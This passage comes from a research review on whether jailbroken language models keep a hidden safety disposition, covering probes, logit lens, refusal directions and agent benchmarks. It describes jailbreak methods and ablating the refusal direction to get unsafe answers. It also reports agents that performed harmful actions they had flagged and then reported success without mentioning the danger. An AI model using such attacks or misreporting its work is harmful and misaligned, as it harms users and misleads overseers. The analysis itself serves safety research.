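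They turned this into a defence that checks a random 20% of the steps in a reply and substitutes a fixed refusal if the loss falls below the threshold. Because some overlap remained, they also fine-tuned the copy of the model that does the checking on about 900 labelled examples, raising the probability of the disclaimer after harmful replies and lowering it after harmless ones. Averaged over seven attacks, Qwen's replies were safe 31.0% of the time with no defence, 32.7% with SafeDecoding and 95.1% with the new defence.

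The SafeDecoding figure counts against Xu and colleagues' inference that the method works by amplifying an awareness that safety-trained models share. Zhao and colleagues trained a new expert for Qwen with the original training scripts, and SafeDecoding made almost no difference on average. Against one attack, it cut the share of safe replies from 93.8% to 67.5%. Qwen has stronger safety training than Vicuna had, so SafeDecoding should have helped more if the inference were correct.

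Fine-tuning taught the checking model the signal that the defence relies on, so the 95.1% doesn't show how much awareness Qwen already had. A separate comparison shows how the untuned models did on three of the attacks. A false alarm is a reply that the defence stopped on one of XSTest's 250 alarming but harmless prompts.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B: safe replies | Qwen: false alarms | Mistral 7B: safe replies | Mistral: false alarms |
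|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6% | – | 10.5% | – |
| Signal before tuning | 90.3% | 23 | 87.4% | 17 |
| Signal after tuning | 93.1% | 18 | 97.8% | 11 |

On these attacks, most of the protection came from a signal that the models had before tuning. The small number of false alarms suggests that alarming words alone don't explain the signal. The untuned signal was less reliable against an attack that disguises the harmful words in a request. With it, Llama 3.1 8B replied safely 48% of the time and Qwen3 8B 50%, and tuning raised these figures to 75% and 69%.

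This is good evidence that an attacked model can still distinguish harmful text from harmless text. Whether it is also evidence of a safety disposition depends on how base models do on the same measurement, which Zhao and colleagues don't report. Any good predictor of text should expect "illegal and unethical" to complete that sentence after instructions for a burglary, just as a novelist with no objection to burglary could.

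The signal also depends heavily on the phrase. In untuned Qwen under one attack, the typical probability was 56% for "illegal and unethical", 10% for "against the law" and 1% for "not allowed and harmful". Some of that difference reflects how common each phrase is, but it suggests that the method relies partly on a stock expression. An outside rule also stops the reply, and the model would have carried on without it.

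### Reasoning models that review their own reasoning

Researchers can also look for hidden awareness by asking a model to judge its own reasoning. In *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected requests that had drawn harmful answers from two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. They showed each model the request again with its own earlier reasoning, and asked whether that reasoning had considered safety enough. The models identified the risk in 44.79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of requests. Miao and colleagues call this ability latent safety awareness, and argue that it is usually inactive while a model writes its answer.

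The 100% at the top of that range means little because it rests on a single request: Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to only 0.5% of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts. The DeepSeek model failed far more often, so its figures are more reliable. It identified the risk in 82% of its failures on one set of plain harmful requests, but in only 45% on a set of jailbreaks. It therefore missed the risk in more than half of the successful jailbreaks, even when it had to look for one. In those cases, the attack may have kept the model from recognizing the harm at all, which would mean there was no safety response to suppress.

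The test also covered only requests that had produced harmful answers. A model that finds fault with any reasoning it checks would score 100%, so the rates are hard to interpret without a comparison with harmless requests, which Miao and colleagues do not report for this test.

They then trained models to write a safety review between the reasoning and the answer whenever a request looked risky. Across four models, the average jailbreak success rate fell from 27.2% to 7.8%, while refusals of alarming but harmless requests hardly changed (3.5% to 3.6%). The models wrote all the training replies themselves, so they must already have been able to explain the risks. But the requests came from datasets already sorted into general, harmful and jailbreak requests, so the training may have taught the models when to look for a risk. *R1-ACT* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have enough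 safety knowledge but fail to activate it while they reason, and that activating it explicitly reduces unsafe answers.

### Leaving the conversation

A habit of opening with refusal phrases shouldn't affect what a model does when it can object in some other way. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, let models leave a conversation by calling a tool, outputting a particular string, or answering an inserted question about whether they wanted to continue, depending on the version of the test. To test jailbreaks, they placed a jailbreak prompt and a compliant reply before each of 1,630 requests, about 90% of them harmful.

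Jailbreaks lowered refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B but tended to make the models leave the conversation more often. The estimated rate of leaving without refusing was as high as 34% under some jailbreaks, compared with 0% to 2% without one. A suppressed disposition could produce this pattern if the jailbreak blocked the refusal and the model expressed its aversion by leaving instead.

The 34% needs careful reading. A model that calls the tool may write nothing else, so Ensign and colleagues could not observe directly whether it would also have refused. They measured the two rates separately and multiplied them for each request:

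$$P(\text{leave and not refuse}) \approx P(\text{leave}) \times P(\text{not refuse})$$

This estimate rises when refusals fall, even if the model leaves no more often. Suppose a model leaves 34% of conversations with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreak cuts refusals from 95% to zero. The estimate rises from 1.7% to 34%. Ensign and colleagues report that leaving itself also tended to increase, but the rise in the estimate can greatly exaggerate that increase. The estimate also assumes that leaving and refusing are independent. If a model refuses in half of its conversations and leaves exactly those conversations, the estimate is 25%, but the true rate of leaving without refusing is zero.

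It is also unclear what the models were responding to. They sometimes left harmless role play, and many jailbreaks use role play, so the format may explain some of the departures. Qwen also left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, and some models left over topics that were only disgusting. Which requests a model left varied considerably with the method. Using the same jailbreaks with harmless requests would show how much of the effect depends on harm.

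Leaving doesn't necessarily protect anyone, because in the version with the interrupting message, the model answers the request before deciding whether to leave. A
 different observation fits a concern for consequences better. When a request mentioned a bomb in a crowded building, the model refused but stayed, and Ensign and colleagues suggest that it stayed because it might still talk the user out of the attack. However, they had searched for prompts that would produce refusals without departures, so this example illustrates their explanation but doesn't test it.

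The result is still evidence against the simplest wording-habit reading, because a tendency to begin with "Sorry" can't make a model call a tool. Something else must cause the departures, though it could be a second habit, such as withdrawing from anything that looks like a jailbreak.

### Recognizing harm without acting on it

The main objection to all this evidence is that a model can recognize harm without caring about it. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide this gap can be. It tests agents that operate a computer for a user, on tasks where the harm appears only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one task, which involves no attack or malicious user, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session. One screen shows that the guest is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub.

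Zhou and colleagues first showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed. With written reasoning switched on, the models answered that the action should stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks, but in only 9% to 15% of matched safe ones. The safe tasks provide a comparison that the reasoning-review test lacked, and they show that the models could tell the cases apart. As agents, the same models carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions, and they had opposed 81% to 89% of these when asked. In most of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model stated the danger in its reasoning, confirmed the action, and then reported success without mentioning the problem. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) similarly describes agents that, while pursuing a performance target, did things they later identified as unethical.

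A correct answer to "Is this harmful?" is therefore poor evidence of a disposition to avoid harm. This weakens the arguments from latent safety awareness and from the likelihood of "illegal and unethical", since both measure whether the model recognizes harm.

However, the agents were not simply indifferent to harm. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the danger, general-purpose open and flagship models carried out the harmful action in only 1% to 22% of tasks. Zhou and colleagues also ran a control that replaced safety limits with budget limits on the same kinds of screen. With reasoning on, a DeepSeek agent broke the budget limit in 93% of tasks and caused harm in 53% of the matching safety tasks. Facts on the screen influenced its actions weakly whether they concerned safety or money, though safety facts had somewhat more influence.

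The failure was partly that the agent did not judge the task harmful when it was about to act. Zhou and colleagues interrupted one DeepSeek model just before its final click and asked whether to go ahead. It objected in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the key fact was on the site record in front of it, but in only 2% to 14% when the fact had come from an earlier email. An agent that has lost track of a danger may still be disposed to avoid it, though this can't explain the runs in which the model had just stated the danger in its reasoning.

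The gap was much smaller in the Claude and GPT models that Zhou and colleagues tested. None of the five configurations carried out the harmful action in more than 3.6% of tasks, although three of them also did not complete a third or more of the safe tasks. Results from open models may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly recognition affects behaviour in the leading commercial models.

A model's reasoning can also weaken its recognition of harm. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models that had begun answering plain harmful requests after further training on harmless subjects such as mathematics and code. Some invented excuses, such as assuming that a request for ways to steal credit card data came from a security professional. In more than 85% of such cases, the reasoning had identified the request as harmful.

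A model's use of excuses does not prove that it has an aversion to harm, because it may have learned them from pretraining text, which contains many examples of people talking themselves into things. Yong and Bach found none of the common excuse phrases in the reasoning data used to train one of the models, so that model had not simply copied them from there, but it could still have picked them up in pretraining.

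Yong and Bach's measurements of that model's hidden states are more helpful. They used one direction to track the perceived harmfulness of a request and another to track the model's readiness to comply. In the example they followed sentence by sentence, perceived harmfulness fell and readiness to comply rose as the excuses accumulated. When they artificially restored perceived harmfulness after an excuse, the model could return to refusing. Perceived harmfulness therefore had some control over behaviour, at least in this model, and the excuses appear to have worked by lowering it.

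## What the logit lens and probes find inside an attacked model

Yong and Bach could follow perceived harmfulness from sentence to sentence because they measured hidden states as well as reading the reply. Researchers who look for a refusal inside a model that is about to comply mostly use the logit lens and probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as harmfulness, from hidden states. Both tools can show that hidden states contain information, but not, by themselves, that the model uses it.

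### How the logit lens works

To get logits, a model first normalizes its last hidden state, rescaling the numbers to a standard size, and then multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for each token. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed applying the same two steps to earlier layers. For the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ after layer $\ell$, the lens gives

$$p^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U \operatorname{Norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

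where $W_U$ is the output matrix and $\operatorname{Norm}$ is the model's final normalization.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and normalization divides both by their root mean square. In a middle layer the state is (1, 7). The root mean square is 5, so the normalized state is (0.2, 1.4). If the row for "Sure" is (2, 0) and the row for "Sorry" is (0, 2), the logits are 0.4 and 2.8, and "Sorry" gets 92% of the probability. Later layers then add (13, −5), which makes the final state (14, 2). This normalizes to (1.4, 0.2), so "Sure" gets 92%. The lens shows that later layers reversed a refusal, which can't be seen from the 8% left on "Sorry" in the output.

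That story could be wrong, because the output matrix fits the last layer and earlier layers may store information differently. If the second number tracks the topic of the request in the middle layer, the lens will still turn it into "Sorry". Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gives some tokens systematically too much probability in earlier layers. Their correction, the tuned lens, adjusts each layer's state before reading it:

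$$p^{(\ell)}_{\text{tuned}} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U \operatorname{Norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\right)$$

Training a tuned lens adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible on ordinary text. If a large second number rarely leads to "Sorry", the trained lens gives it less weight. A tuned lens therefore shows what a hidden state usually leads to, which would suit the study of interrupted refusals, but studies of refusal mostly use the plain lens. The plain lens is most reliable for comparing harmful and harmless requests at the same layer, since a constant bias towards a word affects both.

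### Refusal words in the middle layers

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, used the logit lens to compare harmful and harmless requests in Llama 3.1 8B, without any attack. For harmful requests, "cannot" appeared in earlier layers and "I" replaced it in later ones. Harmless requests mostly produced "Here". The order for harmful requests is surprising because "I" comes before "cannot" in the reply. Earlier layers seem to encode the gist of the refusal, and later layers seem to determine its first word. If so, the lens could help show whether an "I" at the start of a reply begins a refusal.

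Yeo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 100 attack prompts and 500 harmless instructions to write out the user's intent before answering. An attack that has another model rewrite the request succeeded 19% of the time, down from 88%, and one that combines a template with an optimized suffix succeeded 7% of the time, down from 90%. The logit lens also no longer showed the refusal pattern. For both harmful and harmless requests, it now showed words like "first", "the" and "to", which open the model's statements of intent.

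This model had become much harder to attack, but anyone judging safety by refusal tokens would have concluded that it had lost its safety training. Its hidden states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The training had moved the decision to a later point in the reply, so the lens was applied at the wrong point. The same problem arises with output probabilities in Kim and Kim's models trained only on reasons.

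The statements of intent also helped models without the extra training. When Yeo and colleagues added them to attack prompts that had previously worked, far fewer succeeded on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, though the effect on Qwen 2.5 7B was limited. One explanation is that the attacks had kept these models from recognizing the request, so there had been no refusal to suppress. Another, which fits the wording-habit reading, is that a plain description of the harm is the kind of text that usually leads to "Sorry".

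### Two signals at once

The most detailed layer-by-layer evidence on models under attack comes from *JailbreakScope*, in which He, Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. In Llama 2 7B, the logit lens results differed considerably between attacks. With one optimized suffix, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the top five tokens, and "Sure" pulled well ahead only in the last few layers. This resembles the Vicuna example that opened the discussion of residual refusal. With nested stories, most prompts produced words that fitted the task, and no refusal words appeared. In an example where another model had rewritten the request, only refusal words appeared, much as they do for a plain harmful request.

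He and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that contribute most to these words. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. In Llama 2 7B, a head in layer 21 (the refusal head) did the most to favour "Sorry" over "Sure" on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 (the affirmation head) did the most to favour "Sure" on harmless ones. The table shows how active each head was, scaled so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head scores 1 on plain harmless ones.

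| Prompt to Llama 2 7B | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Optimized suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting by another model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Automated search for readable prompts | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Request hidden in code | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Nested stories | 0.10 | 1.00 |

He et al. conclude that every attack suppresses refusal components and strengthens affirmative ones. Their results don't support the claim about suppression for the suffix and rewriting attacks, which leave the refusal head fully active and switch on the affirmation head beside it. Under those attacks, competing scores outweigh the refusal. Under nested-story attacks, the refusal head barely responds, so there is little refusal to outweigh.

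A fully active refusal head is weaker evidence for a suppressed disposition than it first appears, because the head also promotes polite openings on harmless requests. It promotes "sorry" and "forg", the start of "forgive", on harmful requests, and words like "Hi", "Hello" and "welcome" on harmless ones. The head may simply promote whichever polite opening suits the request, which is close to what the wording-habit reading describes.

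The table would be stronger evidence against the noise reading if it included harmless requests with the same suffix. Without them, we can't rule out that the suffix itself activates the head. Harmless requests can also activate such a head without any attack. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal head scored 0.56 on them, which makes its score of 0.85 under the suffix attack less impressive.

In one automated-search example, Llama 2 opened with a refusal but later answered the request. The refusal head was strongly active at the start and then faded. The wording-habit reading predicts this, since a habit of opening with an apology no longer applies once the apology is over.

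### Harm detected early, refusal written late

The refusal and affirmation heads are in the later layers of Llama 2, and in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, "sorry" likewise became the leading token only in late layers. If a model recognizes harm much earlier, some mechanism has to connect that recognition to the output, and that connection could fail.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found such a failure without any attack. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, because models of this kind often refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in other languages. They translated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, then used the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of prompt as a harmfulness direction. In layer 11 (the last is layer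 18), this direction was almost the same in every language. Its cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. While the model reasoned about requests in these languages, mostly in English script, the logit lens showed "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9.

The change that accompanied a refusal was almost unrelated to the harmfulness direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 in any layer. It was also much larger in later layers, growing from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18, though hidden states tend to grow through a model anyway. In the last layer, the parts of the model most associated with harm in English had almost no overlap with those for the Indian languages. The model therefore seems to recognize harm in a form shared across languages but turn that recognition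 into a refusal in ways that differ by language, which could explain why it refuses unevenly.

Kompella and Mahajan tested the connection by adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden state at layer 10 and using the logit lens to see how far the effect persisted through later layers. The table gives the natural log of the probability of refusal tokens.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 (output) |
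|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
| Harm signal added | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |

The added signal made refusal tokens 5.5 times as likely at layer 10 and 1.9 times as likely at layer 14, but slightly less likely at the output. With or without the signal, their output probability was around $10^{-17}$, so no realistic amount of sampling would produce one. A reasoning model starts by reasoning, so "Sorry" may be unlikely at that position whatever the request. Still, the result shows that the output can reveal very little about a signal that is clearly present eight layers earlier.

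When Kompella and Mahajan added the signal again at every token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size led it to refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Recognition of harm apparently influences refusal gradually, as the model writes.

They also found attention in the last layer that pushes against refusal. Halving its contribution made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered but only one of 35 harmless ones, so the change did not simply make the model refuse everything. This is close to what "suppressed" literally means. However, the opposing component is also active when the model refuses, so it is a permanent part of the model. Handfield and Bird's objection to masks that belong to the thing itself therefore applies, and one could equally say that Sarvam-30B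 has a weak disposition to refuse in these languages. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar pair of opposing components.

### How a probe can go wrong

A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state $h$ and converts it into a probability:

$$\hat{p}(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled examples, leaving the language model unchanged. If the probe then predicts the labels of new examples well, the hidden state contains information that correlates with the label.

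A probe may be detecting topic, vocabulary or length rather than harm, because it will use any difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers therefore match the wording of the two groups as closely as they can, and test the probe on kinds of attack absent from its training data. They also train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels, because a hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter model can have 4,096 numbers, enough for a probe to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred prompts. The first probe has to score higher than the second to be evidence of a real signal.

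In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used several of these controls and still had to withdraw a result. They compared 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones matched by theme, in plain text and in encodings that disguise the letters. Length alone still separated the groups with an AUC of 0.654, because the harmful requests were about twelve characters longer. A probe for the content of the request passed the shuffled-label test on 14 of 15 encodings. Only two encodings passed when the probe had to do better on them than on encodings the model couldn't read.

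For the withdrawn result, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a probe to detect harm in the plain requests and applied it to encoded versions of the same requests. It separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly in all four models, but it was recognizing individual requests, so its accuracy did not show that the models still represented harm behind the encoding. The probe had been trained on the plain text of every request, and when a model can decode a request, its hidden state stays close to the one for the original. When the researchers tested the probe on requests left out of training, its AUC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811. Neither the shuffled labels nor the unreadable encodings had revealed the problem.

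These results leave open whether the encoding destroys a model's information about harm or only stops the model from using it. The suppressed-disposition reading requires that the information survive unused, but the lower scores are weak evidence that it is destroyed.

An attack's format can also mislead a probe. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With lookalike letters and a template announcing the encoding, it refused 99% of both. The template alone, around ordinary text, raised refusals of harmless requests to 83%. A probe trained to predict refusals from such prompts could score very well by detecting the template. The missing comparison in He and colleagues' study matters because an attack's format can cause refusals by itself.

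### What probes read before the reply

With ordinary prompts, probes reach very high accuracy long before the last layer. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 10,000 prompts, half of which models should refuse. To reduce differences in style, they had another model rewrite prompts from each half in the style of the other. They also kept similar prompts together when splitting the data into training and test sets. The best linear probes in the first half of the layers were 99.3% accurate for Llama 3.2 3B, 99.2% for Qwen3Guard 4B and 99.5% for Qwen 3.6 27B.

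These are careful controls, but the labels came from the datasets, not from what each model did. The probes therefore detect whether a prompt is of a type that calls for refusal, not whether the model is about to refuse. Accuracy was also similar across most layers. If a very early layer does about as well as a middle one, much of the signal may be topic or vocabulary, which is available to a model almost immediately. Collu and colleagues caution that high accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses the information.

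Probe scores vary much more between datasets than between layers. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) report F1 scores of 99% on one dataset and 83% and 84% on two others for probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful examples caught. The 99% came from a jailbreak dataset, but they had left out its adversarial prompts, so that score measures how well the probe recognizes plain harmful requests.

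Khatri and colleagues conclude from the results that the model organizes safety information in a linearly separable form. But their probe was a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, so it could have found patterns that no linear probe would detect. When a probe does more computation itself, its success is weaker evidence of what the language model had already computed.

### Signals that fade before the reply

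Probes that read only the last token before the reply look less reliable on attack prompts. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes on plain prompts in three chat models, then placed held-out harmful requests inside attack templates. The table shows how many prompts the probes flagged as harmful. Its lower half gives results for a method that follows the hidden state through the whole prompt.

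| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probe on last token* | | | |
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in attack templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Alarming but harmless (XSTest) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| *Path through the prompt* | | | |
| Requests in attack templates | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Alarming but harmless (XSTest) | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

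In all 279 cases across the three models where Doda could locate the original request inside a missed prompt, the same probe flagged the request at those earlier tokens. This is not evidence that the model recognized the harm before the attack hid it, because the probe's highest score anywhere in the prompt also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt.

The sequence of hidden states across the prompt is more informative than the last token's state alone. Doda fitted one statistical model to the sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then checked which fitted a new prompt better. This caught at least 89% of the attacks that the last-token probe had missed. Neither model was fitted to any attacks, which makes the result more convincing. But Doda didn't test harmless requests in the attack templates, so the method may have flagged some prompts because of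 their template.

Doda's study also measures what the probes detect, not whether the models went on to answer, so a missed prompt may not have been a successful attack. On average, the missed prompts differed from harmless ones mainly in directions the probe could not detect, so a miss does not mean that the model treated the prompt as harmless.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used causal tracing to look for signals that affect the output. This method changes or restores hidden states at particular layers and tokens and measures the effect on the model's response. They found that a few positions before the end of the prompt were important for building a refusal. The activity there, which they call the refusal trajectory, often persisted when an optimized suffix suppressed the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. A detector based on this trajectory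 found several kinds of jailbreak more reliably in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, although Hu and colleagues treat encoded requests as a boundary case.

This is better evidence for suppression than an ordinary probe can give, because the persisting activity helps produce refusals when there is no attack. But it doesn't show what the activity represents. A process that detects a familiar type of request and prepares an apology would also leave a trajectory, and the suffix could block it in the same way.

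Reasoning models can lose the refusal signal even later. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), Yin and colleagues used a probe to track refusal through the written reasoning of several partly safety-trained models. The signal dropped sharply at the final positions, where the model writes a fixed sequence of tokens that closes its reasoning. They traced the drop mainly to attention heads that suppress refusal. Like the opposing attention in Sarvam-30B, these heads are part of the model, not of an attack.

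The refusal signal builds up during the reasoning and collapses just before the reply begins. This is a problem for the simplest version of the wording-habit reading, because if refusal were only a way of opening a reply, we would not expect this pattern. But the tokens that close the reasoning are also unusual text, and a probe may give misleading scores on them. It is therefore important to compare the drop with what happens on requests the model does refuse. If the signal stays high through the same closing tokens there, the drop reflects something about the decision.

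### From readable to used to valued

Kompella and Mahajan trained another probe on Sarvam-30B to identify which of six languages a prompt was in. It was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. These results don't show that the model cares about any of the languages. A probe that detects harm with 99% accuracy provides the same kind of evidence, so it doesn't show what the model values either.

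To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether behaviour changes, as interventions on refusal and harmfulness directions try to do. Causal tracing and the repeated harm signal in Sarvam-30B provide partial evidence of such use. A value requires more, including sensitivity to how severe the harm is. Collu, Khatri and Doda trained their probes on two labels, so good probe performance doesn't show whether a model distinguishes a minor fraud from a mass poisoning. A simple extension would be to run such a probe on requests of graded severity and check whether the model's refusals follow the probe's score.

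High probe accuracy on plain requests fits all three readings of residual refusal probability. It fits even the noise reading, because a model can represent harm accurately while the small probability left on "Sorry" means nothing. The late appearance of refusal words doesn't favor any reading either, because the model has to form a first token at some layer whether it is expressing a considered judgement or repeating an automatic phrase.

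The refusal trajectory is harder to explain as noise, at least for suffix attacks, because the activity that persists normally contributes to refusal. The shared harmfulness direction in Sarvam-30B is evidence against a habit tied to particular words, since Tamil and English requests have few words in common, but it is weaker evidence against a habit that responds to meaning. In Llama 2, the lens and probe results for nested stories were much like those for harmless prompts, which fits neither suppression nor a strong leftover habit. The model most likely never classified those requests as ones to refuse.

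Developers are already building safety tools on internal signals of this kind. Khatri and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers++, a system in which small probes matched separate safety classifiers at a fortieth of the cost. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own hidden states into readable text, and says that such techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

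## What refusal and harmfulness directions show about cause

Changing a hidden state partway through the computation can show whether the model uses the information a probe detects there. A car's fuel gauge and the fuel in its tank both predict how far the car will go, but only draining the tank stops the engine. Hidden states for harmful and harmless requests differ along many directions, and some of these may, like the gauge, predict behavior without affecting it.

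### Adding and removing a direction

Researchers usually find a direction by comparing averages. They average the hidden states at one layer and one token over a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract. The result is a difference-in-means direction:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding the direction shifts a hidden state $h$ the way harm usually shifts it. Removing the direction deletes whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

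$$h_{\text{added}} = h + r \qquad\qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ rescaled to length 1, and $\hat r \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends in that direction.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the average state is (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (4, 3) and $\hat r$ is (0.8, 0.6). Adding $r$ to a typical harmless state turns it into a typical harmful one. A harmful request with the state (6, 2) extends 6 units along the direction. Removing that component leaves (1.2, −1.6), which extends 0 units along it. Every other request also ends up at 0, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell requests apart.

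Adding a large multiple of a direction to a hidden state can produce a state unlike any that a real prompt would cause, and the model may then write nonsense or refuse for reasons unrelated to the direction. Researchers usually check for this by adding a random vector of the same size and comparing the results.

### One direction that controls refusal

The standard refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones, then chose the direction that best controlled refusal on separate examples.

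Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals and led the models to give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Adding the direction may have caused the model to represent yoga as harmful, or it may only have started a refusal, and the model then made up a reason for it.

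Removing the refusal direction did little damage to the abilities that Arditi and colleagues tested. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

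If researchers choose a direction for its effect on refusal phrases, it's no surprise that it controls them. *COSMIC* (2025) reduces this worry because it selects directions by comparing hidden states, without looking at the output text. These directions steer models about as well as those chosen using refusal phrases.

Arditi and colleagues also examined how an attack affects the refusal direction. They ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B alone, with a suffix optimized to prevent refusal, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the hidden states pointed strongly in the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with a random suffix. With the optimized suffix, they closely resembled the states for harmless requests. In those runs, the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request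 to the suffix.

The random suffix is a good control because it shows that extra text alone doesn't weaken the signal. But this result comes from one suffix on one small model. He et al. found that Llama 2's refusal head stayed fully active under an optimized suffix, so even attacks of the same type may work differently.

Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction extracted from one language covered by safety training also works in others. "Sorry" and its counterparts in other languages are different tokens, so the direction can't simply encode an English word. It could still encode a habit of declining, whatever the language.

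### Separating harmfulness from refusal

A direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests could represent harm, refusal or both, and Arditi and colleagues did not determine which. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by measuring at the last token of the user's request, $t_{\text{inst}}$, and at the last token of the whole prompt, $t_{\text{post-inst}}$, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. They suspected that refusal forms at these markers, because models refuse less often when the markers are missing.

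Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked at plain requests that models had handled wrongly, and checked whether the hidden states for these requests were closer to those for harmful requests that the models refused or to those for harmless requests that they answered.

| Request | Closer at the end of the request to | Closer at the end of the prompt to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
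| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the hidden states follow harm. By the end of the prompt, they follow what the model is about to do. *HARC* (2026), a later paper on the same two signals, defines the directions by taking the same difference in means at each position:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}}(t_{\text{inst}}) - \mu_{\text{harmless}}(t_{\text{inst}})$$

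$$v_{\text{refusal}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}}(t_{\text{post-inst}}) - \mu_{\text{harmless}}(t_{\text{post-inst}})$$

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the refusal and harmfulness directions is only about 0.1, but adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that recognizing harm would call for an affirmative word.

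| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer as a changed judgement of harm would, even though this meant answering "Certainly" where a habit of refusing would favour "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't just another refusal direction.

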